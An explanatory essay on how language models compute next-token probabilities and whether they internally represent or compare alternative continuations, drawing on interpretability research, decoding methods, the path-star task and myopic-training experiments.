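# Whether next-token prediction in language models involves representing and weighing alternative continuations

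## How a language model produces the next token

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. A separate procedure picks one of these words or pieces, the software appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Chatbots produce all their text by repeating these steps.

The loop does not specify how the network computes the probabilities. The network might simply pick the likeliest continuation, as people often put it. It might form several possible continuations and compare them before choosing one, much as a writer might try out two endings of a sentence. Or, in between these, the probabilities might reflect many possible continuations without the network ever spelling out any of them. Part of the disagreement is about words, since "the likeliest continuation" can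 mean at least two different things. The rest is about what researchers find when they look inside the network.

### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, each of which is a word or part of a word. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens.

The network first turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. The vector at one token position after one layer is a *hidden state*. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) looked for traces of upcoming words in GPT-J-6B, an older open model with 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. One complete run from text to probabilities is a *forward pass*.

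A layer does two things to a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write them as two additions:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the previous layer's output, and $h'_\ell$ is that state after attention has added to it. *Attention* moves information between positions. Each position computes a query, a key and a value. The network compares a position's query with the keys, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds in the values in those proportions. A mask limits each position to using itself and earlier tokens. The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms each position separately.

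Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, so what one layer writes can stay readable many layers later, even if no later layer uses it. Attention also lets every later position read the hidden states of earlier ones. A network could therefore work something out at the end of one line of verse and use it at the end of the next. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens. A forward pass runs only once through a fixed number of layers, so any comparison of candidates within that pass has to fit within those layers.

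After the last layer the network takes the hidden state $h$ at the final position and computes its inner product with a stored vector $u_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result, $z_v = \langle h, u_v \rangle$, is that token's *logit*, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function converts logits into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

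If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is one higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as probable. The full set of probabilities is called the *output distribution*.

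Every language model weighs alternatives in one sense, because all possible next tokens share the denominator of the softmax, and one can gain probability only if others lose it. Nobody disputes this, but there is disagreement about whether the network also represents *candidates* in a stronger sense, meaning particular later words, answers or paths, before it outputs them.

### What training optimises

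In the first and longest phase of training, pretraining, the network sees text that people have already written and adjusts its parameters so as to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The quantity it minimises, the *training loss*, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident misses are expensive.

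This loss does not reward a best guess. If a given word follows a given context in 45% of cases, the model does best on average by giving it 0.45; both 0.9 and 0.1 would cost more. Aboulalaâ also points out that fitting all the next-token probabilities is the same thing as fitting the probabilities of whole texts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

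$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A next-token objective doesn't imply that a model can look only one token ahead, though people often argue that it does. The loss depends only on the probabilities the network outputs, not on how it computes them. A network that looked up phrase frequencies in an enormous table would get the same loss as one that evaluated five possible endings of the sentence, if both output the same probabilities. We therefore can't tell from the objective alone which kind of network results from training.

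Chatbots go through further training after pretraining, and Wagner and Abend (2026) distinguish two kinds in *Express Your Doubts*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good responses, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward function scores individual responses rather than the distribution over them, so a model trained only to maximize reward would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model.

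Wagner and Abend illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. A model that estimates the distribution should give "heads" a probability of 0.6, but a model rewarded for each correct call should always predict heads, which means giving it a probability of 1. After reinforcement learning, then, an output distribution partly reflects what earned reward, rather than only estimating how text tends to continue. Reinforcement learning also optimises beyond the next token more directly, since an early token gets credit or blame for the whole response it led to. The forward pass still works the same way, ending with logits and a softmax.

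### From probabilities to a token

The network outputs a probability distribution, and a *decoding rule* outside the network turns it into text. Developers can change this rule without changing any of the network's parameters. Aboulalaâ objects to the phrase "predict the next best word" because the model supplies probabilities for the entire vocabulary, and choosing one token from them is a separate decision.

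*Greedy decoding* always picks the token with the highest probability. *Sampling* picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart blindfolded at a line divided into pieces, one per token, with each piece as long as its token is probable. All the knowledge of language is in the lengths of the pieces, since the throw is random.

Developers usually adjust the distribution before sampling from it. *Temperature* divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from above, $T = 0.5$ changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while $T = 2$ flattens them to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Two other common methods, top-k and top-p, discard unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p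 keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, such as 0.9.

*Beam search* instead keeps several partial texts at once, extends each by one token, retains the few with the highest total probability, and repeats. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual score, the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens so far, which implementers often divide by a power of the length to reduce the bias toward short texts. Beam search does store and compare alternative continuations, but a program outside the network does this, and the comparison takes many forward passes.

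A small example shows why these distinctions matter. Suppose the next token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. Two continuations are equally likely after A, while after B one has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. The second column of the table gives the probability of each full sequence, found by multiplying the probabilities along its path. This is also how often plain sampling produces that sequence. The other two columns give the probabilities under a temperature of 0.5 and under a rule that squares the probabilities of whole sequences and rescales them to sum to one.

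| Sequence | Probability (plain sampling) | Temperature 0.5 | Whole sequences squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first continuation | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| A, second continuation | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| B, likely continuation | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| B, unlikely continuation | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

The most likely next token is A, but the most likely sequence begins with B. Greedy decoding picks A and so can never produce that sequence, while a beam search that keeps two partial texts finds it. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely sequence less likely to be sampled here, reducing its probability from 0.36 to 0.30, even though people tend to think a lower temperature makes a model stick to its most probable text.

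Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that a low temperature favours sequences that are likely as a whole. The probability of a first token is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that begin with it: the 0.6 for A is 0.30 plus 0.30. Temperature raises that sum to a power. The rule in the last column, which Karan and Du call the power distribution, raises each sequence's probability to the power before adding. So temperature can't distinguish a token with one very likely continuation from a token with many less likely ones when the sums are equal. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) makes the same point with a similar example of 0.6 against 0.4, and *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) notes that temperature treats each step on its own.

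To sample from the power distribution, Karan and Du let the model write a draft, rewrite it from a randomly chosen point onwards, and keep or reject the new version based on how probable the two versions are. This procedure explicitly generates and compares continuations, again outside the network. It also takes a lot of computation, and *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* reports that, with realistic amounts, such samplers fail to match the power distribution accurately.

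The 0.6 probability for A equals the total probability of every sequence that starts with A. This equality holds for any system that assigns next-token probabilities, even a table of word-pair counts, because the probability of each sequence is the product of its token probabilities. It therefore doesn't establish whether anything in the network corresponds to the separate sequences in the sum.

"Picks the most probable continuation" is therefore a poor description on every reading. The network returns a probability distribution, and the decoding method picks a token from it. Ordinary sampling often picks a token other than the most probable one, and over any substantial length it almost never produces the most probable text. If the leading token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, sampling picks it all ten times in about one of every 2,900 runs. Greedy decoding takes the most probable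 token at each step but can still miss the most probable sequence, as in the example above. Most users wouldn't want that sequence anyway. Aboulalaâ notes that the most probable texts tend to be short, bland or repetitive, and that conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search for that reason.

### Reading hidden states

This description doesn't explain what happens between the first layer and the last. To study that, researchers either try to read the hidden states or change them and observe the effects.

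The oldest tool for reading hidden states is the *probe*, a small, usually linear model that a researcher trains to recover some piece of information from them, such as the part of speech of the current word or the token that will appear three positions later. If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, the information is present in some form, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe's success can mislead researchers. The information can be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. The probe may have detected something correlated with the property, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech. A sufficiently flexible probe can also compute the answer itself from information that the network never used for that purpose.

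The last problem is acute for claims about future words, because text is predictable. "New" makes "York" likely, and a probe can learn that from its own training examples. Pal and colleagues therefore compared their readings of GPT-J with a plain table of word pairs, which on its own guessed the token after next about 20% of the time. A more general check is the control task: train the same probe on random labels, and subtract that accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A stricter test takes the direction $w$ that the probe relies on and deletes it from the hidden state,

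$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

and then sees whether the model's behaviour suffers. If it does, the deleted information probably mattered, though a clumsy deletion can damage its neighbours as well. If it doesn't, the network may simply have kept a second copy somewhere else.

A *lens* translates a hidden state into a ranked list of words. The simplest, the *logit lens*, applies the model's final scoring step directly to a hidden state from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers. This assumes that the middle layers store a word in the same direction as the last layer does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes known problems with this method, which gives unreliable readings from early layers and fails altogether on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The *tuned lens* addresses the mismatch by training a correction for each layer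 so that the reading agrees with the model's final output. But this training means the lens will tend to show the final output rather than the intermediate steps that researchers are looking for.

The *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starts from cause and effect. Nudge a hidden state slightly and the last-layer states shift, at the same position and at every later one. For small nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and the matrix that gives the proportions is the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over a thousand passages of text $x$, over the position $s$ of the nudge, and over every position $r$ from $s$ onwards where its effect can show:

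$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x}\sum_{s \le r} \frac{\partial h_L^{(r)}(x)}{\partial h_\ell^{(s)}(x)}$$

Here $L$ is the last layer and $M$ is the number of terms in the sum. The Jacobian lens multiplies a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and then applies the usual scoring step. The highest-scoring words are those that the hidden state would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to write now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens can in principle detect a word that the model is not about to write, which makes it especially relevant to questions about candidate continuations.

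The Jacobian lens has limitations, some of which bear directly on those questions. In its basic form it covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured which pairs of positions contribute most to the average and found that a small minority dominates, chiefly pairs that lie close together plus a few influential positions. The lens therefore mostly measures effects on tokens that come soon after. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) questions part of that paper's theory, which relies on hidden states being normally distributed when they are known not to be. It also warns that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. According to its analysis, the lens favours directions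 whose effect is large, steady from one token to the next and similar across contexts. The lens could well miss a candidate that the network encodes in a way specific to one prompt.

Another limitation of all lenses is that the scoring step assigns a score to every word in the vocabulary, whatever vector it receives, so some word always ranks second. Two plausible words near the top therefore do not by themselves show that the network is representing two candidates.

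*Sparse features* offer a way to interpret hidden states without tying the interpretation to the vocabulary. Many researchers suspect that a network packs more concepts into a hidden state than the state has dimensions, each along its own direction, with only a few active at any time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of such directions and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them. People then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. Barez and colleagues treat the underlying idea as a hypothesis not yet established for large models, and caution that a direction that works for a concept may be only one of several ways the network represents it.

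### Changing hidden states

To show that a network uses what a probe or lens finds, researchers alter hidden states in the middle of a forward pass and let the remaining layers run. *Steering* adds a multiple of some direction to the hidden state, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$. *Ablation* subtracts the direction or projects it out. Steering with Jacobian-lens directions appears to work in many models besides those for which the lens was first built. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that in 18 of 19 open models, such steering pushed the intended word to the top for at least 92% of words.

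*Swapping* is a more delicate method in which the researcher measures how strongly two words are present in a hidden state and exchanges the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and swapped soccer for rugby before it answered, it named rugby.

*Activation patching* copies all or part of a hidden state from one forward pass into another. For example, Pal and colleagues run GPT-J on "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the model continues with "New York City". They then replace the last hidden state of an unrelated prompt, such as "tell me something about", with the hidden state at the word "in". If the model then continues with "New York City", that single vector must have carried information about the words to come, since nothing else in the second prompt points to New York.

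These interventions differ in how much they prove. A strong enough push along the right direction may make the network produce a word it would otherwise have been very unlikely to produce. This shows that the direction can control the output, but it reveals little about what the network does without intervention. Swapping and patching stay closer to states the network reaches by itself. Even so, if replacing one word's representation with another's changes the output to match, this shows only that the network represented the first word and used it. To show that the network compared two words, an experimenter would have to find both in the same forward pass, strengthen or weaken the less favored one, and observe a shift in the choice between them.

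## The view that the model only scores the next token

On the scoring view, a forward pass turns the text so far into next-token probabilities without representing any particular later word, answer or path. The network can encode a great deal about language and the subject without representing candidate continuations. It then produces a long, orderly paragraph much as improvising actors produce a scene, by fitting each line to the earlier ones without having decided how the scene will end.

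Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe a growing belief that a next-token predictor is "merely an impressive improv artist", and trace the criticism to the computer scientist Yann LeCun and to Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that string words together from statistics about how words combine, without reference to meaning. A system with no grasp of meaning could in principle still choose a word in advance, so the phrase doesn't strictly imply that models only score the next token, although people often use it that way. Recent versions of the view are narrower. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, conclude that hidden states in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, predict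 tokens several positions ahead because different positions need similar information, not because of implicit planning.

LeCun and others have also argued that errors compound. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 200 tokens contains at least one mistake about 87% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that this describes only how a model might fail to carry out a plan. The model's next-token probabilities could still be nearly perfect at every step, in which case a program that checked the text and backtracked could correct the answer. The compounding argument is therefore weak evidence about what a single forward pass computes.

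### Rhyme without a plan

Rhyming verse looks like the hardest case for the scoring view. GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote a poem about an angry turtle whose second-to-last line ends with "kind and true" and whose last line is "If you take the time, he'll be friends with you". Most words that rhyme with "true", such as "hue", "stew" and "queue", could not follow "with". The last line also switches to the second person at its second word, long before the rhyme. It reads as though the model had chosen "you" in advance and built the line to reach it.

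The improvisation account explains the same line through correlations. In the verse GPT-3 learned from, lines that follow "true" presumably end in "you" unusually often, so they also contain more of the words that lead up to "you". The model only has to learn that lines after "true" tend to contain these words. It writes an early "you" because that word is likely there, the early "you" makes more second-person phrasing likely, and by the time the text reaches "friends with", the last word is easy to predict. If the second rhyming word were deleted from every couplet in the training data, a model trained on that data might well still follow "true" with words that lead up to "you", although it could never have learned to aim for the rhyme.

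The quality of the rhymes gives this account a little support. The turtle poem opens with "shell", which suits a turtle, and rhymes it with "tell", which shifts the poem away from his anger and towards his inability to explain it. A poet who considered the two words as a pair would want both to fit. But this is an impression from a few poems by early models, and the finished line can't settle the matter, because a model that represented "you" from the start of the line could have written the same words. Researchers have since run a much better test by intervening on hidden states while models write couplets.

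Another argument is that a model would gain little by working out continuations. Training rewards accurate probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and most passages could continue in a great many ways. If a sentence had ten thousand equally likely continuations, a network that worked out five of them in full would account for only 0.05% of the probability, and this would barely help it divide the rest among the possible next words.

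This argument seems right for open-ended prose but is much weaker for rhyme, computer code or proofs, where few options remain. A couplet may have only three or four sensible rhymes, and each changes which words are likely earlier in the line. A defender can answer that verse makes up a small part of the training data, so the network may handle it with the same general method it uses for everything else. That answer assumes large networks don't learn special mechanisms for uncommon kinds of text, which we can only find out by experiment. The argument also counts only against listing continuations one by one, not against summing over them.

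### Tests in which the first word depends on a later one

If models never look ahead, they should do badly when the right first word depends on something that comes later. Informal tests found such failures in GPT-3 and in GPT-4, which was released in 2023. One prompt defined three functions: f squares a number, g adds 2 and h multiplies by 3. It set x to 4, gave f(h(g(x))) = 324 as an example, and asked for a combination equal to 50. GPT-4 answered f(g(h(x))), which equals 196. When asked directly for the value of that expression, GPT-4 calculated it correctly.

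The outermost function is written first but applied last. If each function appears once, there are six possible orders, and only g(h(f(x))) gives 50. The two orders that begin with f give 196 and 324, so GPT-4's answer was already wrong after its first letter. To get that letter right, the network would have had to evaluate the alternatives, or work backwards from 50, within one forward pass.

In another test, GPT-4 had to make a sentence from the words "broke he saw the". The answer is "he broke the saw", but GPT-4 kept using "saw" as the verb, which leaves no good place for "broke". It made the same mistake when the words came in a different order.

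These tests are old and small, and neither separates looking ahead from other abilities. "Saw" is far more common as a verb than as the name of a tool, so a strong habit of treating it as a verb would explain the second failure equally well. Most people would probably get the function problem wrong too if they had to answer immediately. GPT-4 could find the right combination when told to try several in writing first, so it could do the arithmetic. Graph puzzles test the same ability more cleanly, and researchers have tried them on much newer models.

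### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle, the *path-star task*, with only one hard choice. Several arms of equal length extend from a central start node, and the nodes are labeled with random numbers. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, the start, and a goal at the far end of one arm. It has to write the path from start to goal.

In a graph with the connections 5→2, 7→3, 3→9 and 7→5, the correct path from 7 to 2 is 7, 5, 2. The connections that leave 7 don't show whether to go to 3 or to 5. One could follow both paths from 7 and keep the one that ends at 2. It is easier to start at 2 and trace the connections back to 5 and then 7, since at most one connection leads into each node.

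Ordinary next-token training gets in the way of learning this because it gives the model the correct answer so far at every position, a practice called *teacher forcing*. When the model predicts the final 2, it already has "7, 5" in its input and only needs to look up the connection that begins with 5. The same lookup works for every node on the path except the first one after the start. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

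Once the model has learned the lookup, the later nodes have almost no loss left, so training on them changes the model very little. The remaining training signal comes from the first node, which the model can choose correctly only by getting the whole chain of backward steps right. If one step is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, and the loss doesn't reflect the steps that were right. With ten procedures to choose from at each of five steps, the model would have to find the one combination in 100,000 that works.

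The experiments matched this prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, from scratch, and fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 Large. They used up to 200,000 training graphs. The models fitted their training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape with $d$ arms, they found the right path about $1/d$ of the time, which is chance. When the experimenters inserted a random neighbour of the start as the first node, most models followed that arm to its end whether or not it led to the goal, as the lookup would. Even the models without pretraining could learn the task when the answers were reversed to run from goal to start. The networks could evidently learn to trace a path backwards, but ordinary training didn't teach them to do so before writing the first node.

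Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects stories. In a novel that runs from conflict to backstory to resolution, the writer has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict. A model in training can predict the resolution from the conflict and backstory it has been given, so it may never learn how the writer fitted them together. They didn't test this conjecture.

Other researchers have reproduced the basic failure. An ordinary left-to-right model in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) stayed at chance on new graphs, and *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports 50% accuracy on graphs with two arms. It is less clear that the failure applies to next-token prediction in general, because fairly small changes remove it. The second paper also tested binary trees, where the earlier nodes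 of the answer don't reveal the next one, and next-token training began to work on them.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, attributes the failure to too much help during training. Randomly hiding or replacing some of the answer's tokens made the task learnable, with teacher forcing otherwise unchanged. A model that has to predict a node without seeing its predecessor must take several steps through the graph, so it practices parts of the full chain. The method worked less well as the graphs grew, so the result shows that ordinary models can learn the task, but not that they learn it easily.

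*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that standard left-to-right transformers reached perfect accuracy when they were trained to predict the description of the graph as well as the path. The original experiments trained the model only on the path. Pretraining similarly counts every token of a text towards the loss. The left-to-right transformers still needed far more examples than models that can fill in the path in any order. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), next-token training succeeded on path-star graphs that the network had memorised in its parameters but failed on graphs given in the prompt.

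Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps ahead models can get within one forward pass. They asked only for the first node and trained each model on a single path length, so it couldn't learn from easier graphs first. Here a model counts as reaching a given number of steps if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms, which is a lenient standard. A small transformer without pretraining reached three steps, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached seven from a few examples in the prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. Models trained on five-step graphs could handle up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight never beat chance. Models trained to write out the backward path first solved twenty-step graphs after only 20 training updates.

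The strictest form of the scoring view can't explain these successes. All the arms look alike near the start, so a model that beats chance must have used information from further along. But the results don't favour the deliberation view either. In the small transformer, the only model whose attention Xu and colleagues analysed, attention concentrated on the correct arm and moved from the goal back towards the start on most of the graphs it solved, as if following one path instead of weighing several. When the larger fine-tuned models made errors on longer graphs, they mostly named a node too far along the correct arm, which is also consistent with following one path.

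### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

During training, an error at a later position also adjusts the computation at earlier positions, because the later position draws on them through attention. The scoring view often rests on a simpler argument that omits this effect. It holds that because the loss at each position depends only on the next token, training would not lead the network to compute anything else there.

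Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this explicit by imagining a separate copy $\theta_i$ of the parameters at each position $i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the total training signal is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at position $i$, while the terms with $j > i$ change the computation at position $i$ to improve later predictions. Training can therefore reward preparing for later tokens, even though each prediction concerns one token. In the path-star task, most of this reward disappears because the model can already predict the later nodes by lookup.

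Pal and colleagues found information about later tokens in GPT-J's hidden states, but this doesn't settle whether language models prepare for those tokens. Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways the information could get there. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In *breadcrumbs*, the network computes only what helps with the next token, and the result happens to be useful at later positions too. A defender of the scoring view would expect breadcrumbs.

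To separate them, Wu and colleagues used *myopic training*, which removes the terms with $j > i$. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts those states to improve later predictions. If a myopic model does as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching wasn't needed. They call the difference in loss between the two models the myopia gap.

They first built a task in which preparation should pay. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a marker $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

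$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the marker is 0, the model must repeat the current number. When it is 1, the model must output the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers. The efficient method is to compute each sine when its number arrives and store it, although it has no use at that position. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to do this, and probes found the current number's sine in their hidden states after the first layer. Their loss was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on $p$. Myopic models had a loss between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. Ordinary training taught the network to store the sines even with $p = 0.01$, when each one has about a 90% chance of never being needed.

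English text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of context without any training signal to prepare for later tokens. They also gave a new model the ordinary model's earlier hidden states and trained it purely for the next token. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model gave up little accuracy on the next token to help later predictions.

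Wu and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the gap grew with model size. They take this as a sign that pre-caching matters more in larger models. That may be right, but the models had already gone through ordinary pretraining before the myopic training began, so part of the gap could come from undoing what they had learned. The largest model tested is also small by current standards.

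Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in tiny models trained from scratch on simple children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it. The models and data differ from those of Wu and colleagues, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable, but this one is hard to dismiss. Grammar doesn't explain the gap, since probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model. Pre-caching did contribute to a feature that tracked a token's position in the story.

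They also propose an explanation that Wu and colleagues hadn't considered, which they call *circuit sharing*. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that is useful at some positions tends to appear at others where it does nothing. Their example is a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It represents even the squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, though less accurately than the squares that do. Both pre-caching and circuit sharing contribute to this. So when a probe finds information with no immediate use, the model isn't necessarily preparing for later tokens.

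Retraining Gemma 2 was too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used an indirect measure. They removed one sparse feature at a time and measured the ratio of its effect on later predictions to its effect on the next one. A high ratio suggests pre-caching. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead from a hidden state, and checked which features these maps relied on. At every distance, the maps relied less on features with a high ratio. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

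This is good evidence about ordinary text. But the maps are fitted to work well on average over a large mixed collection, and a feature that stored a rhyme word in the occasional couplet would hardly affect them. Extreme ratios on the same measure, both high and low, were associated with code and other formal material, so the balance may vary a lot between kinds of text.

Pre-caching isn't always evidence that a model represents candidate continuations, either. The stored sine is computed from a number the model has already received, and a network could store many such results without representing any future word. Pre-caching contradicts the scoring view only if the network stores a particular later word or path. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports something closer to that in models trained on path-finding. Their hidden states carried a good deal of information about later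 steps of the path before the models had written them.

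## The view that prediction weighs possibilities without spelling them out

On the inference view, a next-token probability reflects the many ways the text could continue, although the network never spells any of them out. The network represents the situation behind the text, including the subject, the genre, who is speaking and how far the argument has progressed. Similarly, an insurer can estimate a 0.3% chance of fire in a given house without imagining a particular fire, and that estimate covers fires caused by faulty wiring, candles and lightning.

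### Summing over continuations

As in the earlier example with A and B, a token's probability is the total probability of all the continuations that begin with it. To derive this in general, take a text $x$, a possible next token $v$, and a stretch of text $c$ of some fixed length that could follow $v$. The probability of getting $v$ and then $c$ is the probability of $v$ times the probability of $c$ once $v$ is there. If we add this up over every possible $c$, the second factor comes to one, because something has to follow (blanks after the end of a text count as tokens here). That leaves

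$$p(v \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(v, c \mid x)$$

Wagner and Abend point out that if texts can have any length, a next-token model might give some probability to a text that never ends, which a sum over finite texts would miss. They cite criteria that rule out this exception and that common language models meet.

Since this equation holds for any next-token predictor, it becomes a claim about networks only when we replace the continuations with hidden causes. Let $z$ be anything that the text doesn't state but that affects how it continues:

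$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid \text{text})\; p(\text{next} \mid z, \text{text})$$

The first factor is how likely $z$ is given the text, and the second is how likely the next token would be if $z$ were the case. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) gives the example of a line in which a woman draws her sword and calls for heretics to die. The line could come from a realistic account of a medieval world, a fantasy tale or someone playing a video game. Each context has a weight and a corresponding prediction, and the output is the weighted average of these predictions. If the next sentence mentions a games console, nearly all the weight moves to the video game.

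People seldom have to consider several possible contexts at once, because they usually know where they are. Kulveit and colleagues compare a model's training to overhearing conversations that jump every few minutes between years, settings and speakers. A listener in that position would have to keep several contexts in mind, but that is far easier than keeping track of every passage that could follow.

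The weights reflect how people write, which isn't always how the world is. Wagner and Abend mention a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. They also note that one answer can have many wordings. A model may split the probability of heads between "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", so finding the total requires adding the probabilities of all the wordings.

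A network doesn't have to carry out either sum while it runs. Pretraining fits its probabilities to how often each token comes next, regardless of what follows that token, so the frequencies in the training data can already contain the total. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) instead gives a transformer explicit strings of possible future text. It reports that such models beat larger ordinary transformers on several tasks. It also notes that one could train a next-token model to imitate a model that scores whole strings, and so produce its results without repeating its computation.

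Stored tallies can't be the whole explanation, though, because most prompts are new. The network has to compute something that carries over to them from the passages it was trained on.

### An example with "a" and "an"

Suppose the text so far is "My sister works as", and the next noun will be "accountant" with probability 0.40, "lawyer" with 0.35 or "teacher" with 0.25 (invented numbers). "Lawyer" and "teacher" both take "a", so "a" is more likely than "an", by 0.60 to 0.40, even though the most likely noun is "accountant".

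A system could arrive at the article in several ways:

| Process | Probability of "an" in one run | Share of texts with "an" |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the likeliest noun first | 1 | 100% |
| Draw one noun at random, according to the weights | 0 or 1 | 40% |
| Represent all three nouns and add up the weights | 0.40 | 40% |
| Apply a learned frequency for "an" after such texts | 0.40 | 40% |

Pretraining strongly discourages the first process, fixing the likeliest noun, because the loss penalises a model for giving "an" a higher probability than the training text warrants. That process makes more sense after training that rewards correct answers, as with the biased coin. Wagner and Abend add that ordinary pretraining can produce the same behaviour where the training text itself consists of people's best predictions.

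The other three processes produce the same text. After "a", "lawyer" has a probability of 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58, and "teacher" has about 0.42. Over many samples, the three nouns appear 40%, 35% and 25% of the time, as they would if someone had drawn the noun first and then chosen the article to match.

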